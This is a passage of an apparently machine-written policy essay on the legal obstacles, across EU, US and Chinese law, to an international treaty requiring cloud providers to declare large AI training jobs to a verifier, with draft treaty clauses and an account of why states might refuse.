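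It also matters whether the EU or its member countries sign the treaty. Every EU country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention in its own right, and the EU is not a member. If Ireland joined an AI treaty in the same way, the GDPR would still bind it, so the EU would have to agree the rules on personal data. Those rules may need a separate agreement. The Court required the Canadian agreement to rest on the EU's powers over both data protection and police cooperation, but it does not allow the EU to combine powers whose procedures are incompatible. Foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity among governments and gives the European Parliament a small role, whereas an agreement on data protection needs Parliament's consent.

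### The dispute over SWIFT

Parliament can also stop an agreement before any court considers it. SWIFT, a Belgian company, carries payment messages between banks around the world. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records in bulk from a US data centre that held copies of European messages. The *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then reorganised its network so that messages sent within Europe stayed in Europe, and the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving them.

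The EU's governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament rejected it in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, and accepted a revised text that July by 484 to 109.

The revised text still allowed bulk transfers, and most of its safeguards limited what the Treasury could do with the data afterwards. The Treasury could search for a person's payments only if it already had reason to link that person to terrorism, and it had to delete unsearched data within five years. An overseer appointed by the EU could block searches in Washington. Europol, the EU's police agency, had to check that each American request was necessary and as narrow as possible before SWIFT complied.

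An AI verifier could follow the same principle by holding many sealed records and opening few of them. But Europol's check was weak at first. In 2011 the body that supervised its data protection reported that the American requests were too abstract to assess properly, and that Europol had approved them anyway. A national authority's approval of a verifier's requests for names could also become a formality unless the treaty required the verifier to give specific reasons.

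The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether the SWIFT agreement respects the Charter. The agreement predates Opinion 1/15, so negotiators would be safer copying the revised Canadian text.

### When a US treaty needs a statute

A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation, it has the same rank as a federal statute, and the later one prevails if they conflict. A treaty that clearly required providers to report customers to the US national authority could therefore override the Stored Communications Act of 1986.

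Negotiators would be unwise to rely on this. Courts try to read treaties and statutes as consistent, and the Senate often declares that a treaty will need legislation before it has domestic effect. Lawyers also generally accept that only Congress can create crimes and spend public money. A declaration regime would need penalties and inspectors.

A president acting alone has even less power. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a presidential agreement with Canada on potato imports, because Congress had not authorised it and it conflicted with a statute. A presidential deal on AI declarations would face the same objection if it required providers to give customer records to a US agency.

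If a country ratifies the treaty before it passes the statute, it may have promised other countries declarations that it cannot compel its own companies to make. The United States was in this position for 18 months, because the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998.

The statute on cloud declarations would have to require companies to report the listed fields despite the Stored Communications Act. It should let providers object before penalties begin, which *Patel* seems to require. It should require facts, not opinions about whether a model is dangerous. It would also have to authorise the disclosure of trade secrets, so that providers do not risk prosecution for economic espionage when they report to a foreign verifier.

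Congress could do all this without a treaty by passing one statute that authorises the president to conclude an agreement, sets conditions for it and changes domestic law. The statute would need majorities in both houses, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. A treaty would need two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 are present.

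### The channel that Congress opened in 2018

The CLOUD Act is an example of this approach. In 2013 a presidential review group found that foreign governments' requests for evidence through the US government took about ten months on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). The 90-day job in our example would have finished long before an answer arrived.

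Executive agreements under the CLOUD Act let foreign governments request data directly from providers. These agreements lift the ban on disclosure but do not oblige a provider to comply, so any duty must come from the foreign country's own law. The Congressional Research Service also supports the literal reading of the Stored Communications Act, under which the ban on disclosing customer records does not cover foreign governments. A new legal channel for disclosure would therefore be essential for content, but useful for customer records mainly because it would protect providers from lawsuits.

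Section 2523 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets conditions that an agreement must meet, and routine AI declarations would fail most of them.

| Condition | Would a declaration regime meet it? |
|---|---|
| The foreign government protects privacy and respects human rights | Britain could, but China almost certainly could not |
| Each order concerns serious crime | No, because most large jobs are lawful |
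| Each order names a specific person, account or other identifier | No, because a declaration covers every job above the threshold |
| No order targets US persons or anyone in the United States | No, because "US persons" include American companies |
| The foreign government does not use orders to collect information for other governments | Not if the verifier's members share the results |
| An independent authority can review each order | Yes, if the treaty creates one |
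| The United States gets reciprocal access | Yes |

Congress would therefore have to write a new section for AI declarations. It would probably want to keep the 2018 law's procedure, in which the Attorney General certifies an agreement, Congress has 180 days to block it, and the government reviews the certification every five years. A verifier could accept this procedure, despite some uncertainty at each review. It would have more trouble with the law's condition that the United States may declare an agreement inapplicable to any order it thinks improper, because the same power in a verification treaty would let a government withhold the most important record.

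These agreements take a long time to conclude, even with allies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024, and no others appear to be in force. The Trump administration has paused work on one with the EU, according to the Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement*.

### A standing approval in China

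China's constitution does not specify whether treaties outrank statutes. Under a 1990 law on concluding treaties, any treaty that conflicts with existing statutes needs ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. That committee also interprets statutes, so its ratification would settle most doubts about whether declarations were lawful.

China would not need to amend its privacy statute or Article 36 of the Data Security Law, because both already provide for treaties.

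Article 36 requires approval but does not appear to require a separate decision on each record. Chinese officials already approve some exports as a class, since one security assessment can cover three years of transfers. The State Council could issue a regulation that lists the fields in a declaration, names the ministry that collects them and approves every declaration that contains only those fields. The regulation should also cover cryptographic seals, exchanges with the office that makes the codes, and answers to inspectors' questions. An employee who complied with the regulation would have a strong defence to a charge of illegally supplying intelligence, because the regulation would make the supply legal.

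A standing approval would still be easy to revoke. China's Foreign Relations Law, in force since July 2023, requires the state to carry out its treaties, but without harming national sovereignty, security or the public interest. The treaty should therefore require members to give perhaps six months' notice before withdrawing an approval, and to keep declaring jobs that have already started.

### Draft clauses

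A workable agreement would need at least the following clauses. The wording is only a plain-language sketch.

| Clause | Draft wording | Obstacle it would remove or reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | A declaration contains only the items listed in the annex. Anyone who receives more deletes it. | EU objections to vague data demands, US objections to compelled opinions, Chinese fears about "intelligence" |
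| Threshold | Providers declare only jobs above the stated size or rate, calculated by the method in the annex. | EU proportionality rules, the Fourth Amendment |
| Purpose | Governments and the verifier use declarations only to check compliance with this agreement. | The GDPR's purpose limitation |
| Onward sharing | The verifier gives no personal data to governments. No recipient gives a declaration to an intelligence or law-enforcement agency. | EU limits on onward transfers, the possible loophole in the Stored Communications Act, Chinese limits on disclosure to law-enforcement bodies |
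| Retention | The verifier deletes personal data once it has checked the job, unless objective evidence justifies an investigation. | The Charter's limits on storage |
| Notice | Providers tell customers about declarations before they rent chips. The verifier tells people individually if it investigates them, once this can no longer harm the investigation. | The GDPR's transparency rules, disputes over consent |
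| Redress | Anyone whose data the verifier holds can complain to an independent board and then to a tribunal. Their decisions bind the verifier. | The Charter's right to a remedy |
| Provider protection | A provider that files a declaration in good faith does not break any member's privacy, secrecy or contract law by doing so. | Contracts, trade-secret law, blocking statutes, lawsuits under US law |
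| The verifier's own rules | The verifier adopts binding data protection rules and cannot use its immunity to avoid them. | The absence of any national regulator or court with power over it |

Some of this wording comes almost directly from the revised *Agreement between Canada and the European Union on the transfer and processing* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). It requires Canada to delete data that the annex does not list, and an airline that complies with the agreement "is deemed to comply" with EU transfer rules. Canada and the EU affirmed that the agreement is not a precedent for other arrangements, but negotiators can still borrow its wording.

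One of its clauses bars Canada from demanding data that airlines do not already collect for reservations. A similar rule for cloud providers would reassure customers, but it would exclude beneficial owners' details unless providers already collected them. An AI agreement would have to require these details explicitly or do without them.

The computing threshold is most likely to need revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Legislatures could let a technical committee lower the threshold to a stated minimum, but they should decide themselves whether to add fields of personal data to the declaration. Otherwise the committee could broaden the list of declared fields without the public debate that made the list lawful.

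The ban on passing records to intelligence agencies would be hard to enforce. Member governments have to learn from verification at least which companies have broken the limit, and they will tell their intelligence agencies. A realistic clause would therefore let the verifier report which companies broke the limit but require it to withhold individuals' details. The same restrictions would have to bind national authorities, since they see the records first on the filtered route.

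If the verifier needs to identify a person, it could send a query to each national authority and receive a record only if there is a match. The United States is negotiating a biometric agreement with the EU that would let American officials query a European database this way for border security, according to the Atlantic Council. A verifier that suspected that one person owned three companies could ask each authority about that person and learn nothing about anyone else. Opinion 1/15 suggests that an independent body should approve such queries in advance, except in an emergency.

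The Canadian agreement allows data to be kept for up to five years, and Canada must review that period every two years. An AI verifier could justify a shorter limit. It needs to keep a tenant's code and chip-hours long enough to notice a model trained in stages, which might take a year or two, but it rarely needs the engineer's name after confirming that the job followed the rules.

International organisations are normally immune from suit in national courts, and governments cannot search their files. An engineer whose name leaked from an inspectorate in Vienna might therefore have nobody to sue. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) that such immunity can be lawful, and treated access to a reasonable alternative remedy as an important factor. The board and tribunal would provide that alternative, much as arbitration does at the European Patent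 Organisation.

Members should write these rights into the treaty itself. An executive order would be a poor foundation for redress because a president can revoke it at any time. The EU's current arrangement for commercial data transfers to the United States relies on an executive order, not legislation, to answer European concerns about surveillance. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) explains that European privacy advocates object to this. An appeal against the arrangement is before the Court of Justice.

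The clause protecting providers also fails if a court finds that the agreement itself breaches the Charter. The EU can reduce this risk by asking the Court of Justice for an opinion before joining. Governments could also promise to compensate providers that relied on the agreement in good faith.

### Why some states would still refuse

These clauses address legal objections, but a government may still refuse for reasons that better drafting cannot resolve. A country that leads in AI would reveal more than it learned, and one that had hidden a military project would risk exposing it. China might accept a filtered declaration but reject the inspections that make it credible. In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty.

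Governments also currently disagree about access to data across borders. In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, while France and the EU were considering new protections against foreign demands for data, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026). Governments that still disagree over evidence in criminal cases seem unlikely to settle terms soon for sharing records of their most valuable companies.

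The biometric talks suggest that pressure can overcome some of this reluctance. The United States has made such agreements a condition of visa-free travel, which 24 of the 27 EU countries have. The EU is negotiating even though it has never given another country large-scale access to Europeans' data for border security. But pressure can also produce a legally weak agreement. The campaign group Statewatch published a leaked draft of an EU–US data-exchange agreement, apparently the one being negotiated, and argued in *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026) that it conflicts seriously with EU law. If that is right, the Court of Justice could reject the agreement as it rejected the first Canadian one.

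An agreement could still be useful without every important state, because declarations depend on where the chips are. If China refused but Malaysia joined, a Malaysian data centre would have to declare a large job it ran for a Chinese company. The agreement would not cover jobs run inside China, so a Chinese developer that wanted to avoid declarations would have a strong reason to move its work there.
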